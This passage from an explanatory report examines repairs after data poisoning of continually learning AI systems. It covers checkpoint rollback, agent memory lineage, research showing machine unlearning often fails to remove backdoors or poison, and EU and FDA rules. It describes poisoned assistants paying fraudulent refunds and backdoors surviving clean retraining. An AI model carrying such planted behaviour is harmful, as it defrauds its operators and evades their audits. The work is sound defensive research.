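When poisoned data gets through anyway, the simplest remedy is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the attack. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If staff know the trigger, they can find the right checkpoint quickly by testing the middle one, then the middle one of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With an update every five hours, 40 days produce 192 checkpoints, and eight tests are enough to find the first bad one. This assumes the behaviour persisted once the model learned it.

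Restoring an earlier version also removes everything the model has since learned from legitimate records. The shop can replay those records from its log, but it must leave out both the attacker's complaints and the conversations in which the poisoned assistant paid fraudulent claims and customers gave it five stars. If it replays those conversations, the restored assistant may learn the same behaviour again.

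Agents' memories need the same care. An agent can save a false complaint as a note, turn the note into a rule, and add the rule to a skill that another agent copies. Deleting the complaint leaves all of these in place. If staff have a memory lineage, a record of which entries each new entry came from, they can find everything derived from the complaint and delete it, or rebuild a rule using only its honest sources. Otherwise the copies can keep spreading, as they did with one of the coding models that Wu and colleagues tested.

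Few researchers have tested such repairs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad entry, or on what happens when the agent starts learning again afterwards. The survey points out that it is harder to show that an agent has recovered than to show that an attack works. One successful attempt is enough for an attack, but a repair has to hold everywhere the bad lesson might resurface.

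### Why models are hard to clean

Retraining a large model from an old checkpoint can take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to make a model forget particular data. Much of this work on "machine unlearning" aims to let people withdraw their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested whether eight unlearning methods also remove poison. They used an image classifier and GPT-2, a small early language model that they trained to judge film reviews. They gave each method an exact list of the poisoned items and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison.

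The table shows results for an attack meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. Random guessing among the ten classes would score about 10 per cent.

| Treatment | Accuracy, 1.5% poison | Accuracy, 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Train further on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses the old model as a teacher | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Train only the last layers further | 71.2% | 63.8% |
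| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training on the poisoned items | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data nearly repaired this damage, but it usually failed against attacks on particular images, even when overall accuracy looked good. Reversing the training ruined the classifier in this case but worked fairly well against two other attacks on the same type of classifier. It worked less well on GPT-2. An operator therefore cannot know which method to choose without knowing what kind of poison is in the model.

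Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that unlearning methods can pass a common audit while leaving traces of the deleted data in the model. The audit checks whether the model still responds to the deleted items as if it had been trained on them, and most of the methods passed. For a more sensitive test, the researchers added faint random noise to some training images and kept a record of it. They found that the model's responses still correlated with that noise after unlearning.

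They offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned data shifts a model's parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data, so removing its effect takes longer than the methods are run for. It also shifts them in a direction that ordinary data hardly affects, so training on clean data does not reverse the shift. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that large amounts of clean text do little to dilute a backdoor.

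Operators rarely know about all the poison in their training data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that were given only part of the list of poisoned examples. Even full retraining can fail in this situation, because the model learns the same thing again from the undiscovered poison still in the data. When 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, removing 80 per cent of the poison was not enough. For a set of 50,000 images, that means removing 400 poisoned images and leaving 100.

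One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did better. It weakens the weights that matter most to the known poisoned items. It removed a simple backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only a tenth of the poison, presumably because the undiscovered items relied on the same weights. But it also reduced the model's overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the attacker had swapped the labels of two classes, such as cats and dogs. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved on SSD in *Potion*, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

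Later results are still mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. One method kept its accuracy after unlearning 2,500 images with false labels but not after 5,000. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods degrade rapidly when operators have identified less than 80 per cent of the poison. *BackFlush* (2026) confirms that simply reversing the training damages language models indiscriminately. It proposes planting extra associations in the model and then gently removing them, which is meant to remove unknown backdoors at the same time.

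Attackers can also design poisoned data to make unlearning slow and compute-intensive, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes. For now, keeping old checkpoints and a complete log is safer than relying on unlearning, though it helps only as far as staff can find the poisoned data in the log.

### How the law treats continued learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules specifically for systems that keep learning after release, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or judging creditworthiness. They probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund assistant. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system that learns from the careers of people it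 shortlisted gets no data on the good candidates it rejected.

The same article requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists data poisoning among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. According to the data-security company Securiti, developers' measures should prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, so the duty covers reversal as well as prevention, at least in principle.

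The article does not specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand, how long to test an update or whether to keep a frozen version. It also treats feedback loops and attacks separately, although both can affect a learning system by the same route. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a robustness problem that involves no adversary. Neither duty clearly covers a customer who gives false ratings, because the customer is allowed to use the product and rate it. Courts or regulators may have to decide whether such a customer is an unauthorised third party.

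These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. Under the amending regulation, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not make clear whether months of learning could count as such a change.

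Technical standards should eventually make the duties more precise, and developers who follow the standards will be presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development.

Since December 2022, US federal law has allowed medical device manufacturers to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for future changes along with the device itself, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include updates that the device's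 software makes automatically.

Such a plan could commit a manufacturer to a fixed reference test, a frozen comparison and a way to restore the old version. But the guidance is not binding, and the FDA judges each plan individually. A poisoned update that passed the agreed tests could look like an authorised change. The plan also has to describe changes in advance, so it cannot cover a device learning something that nobody foresaw. A manufacturer that discovers an unexpected failure may therefore need a new FDA review before releasing the repair. This would reduce the risk of poisoning but delay improvements based on the failure.
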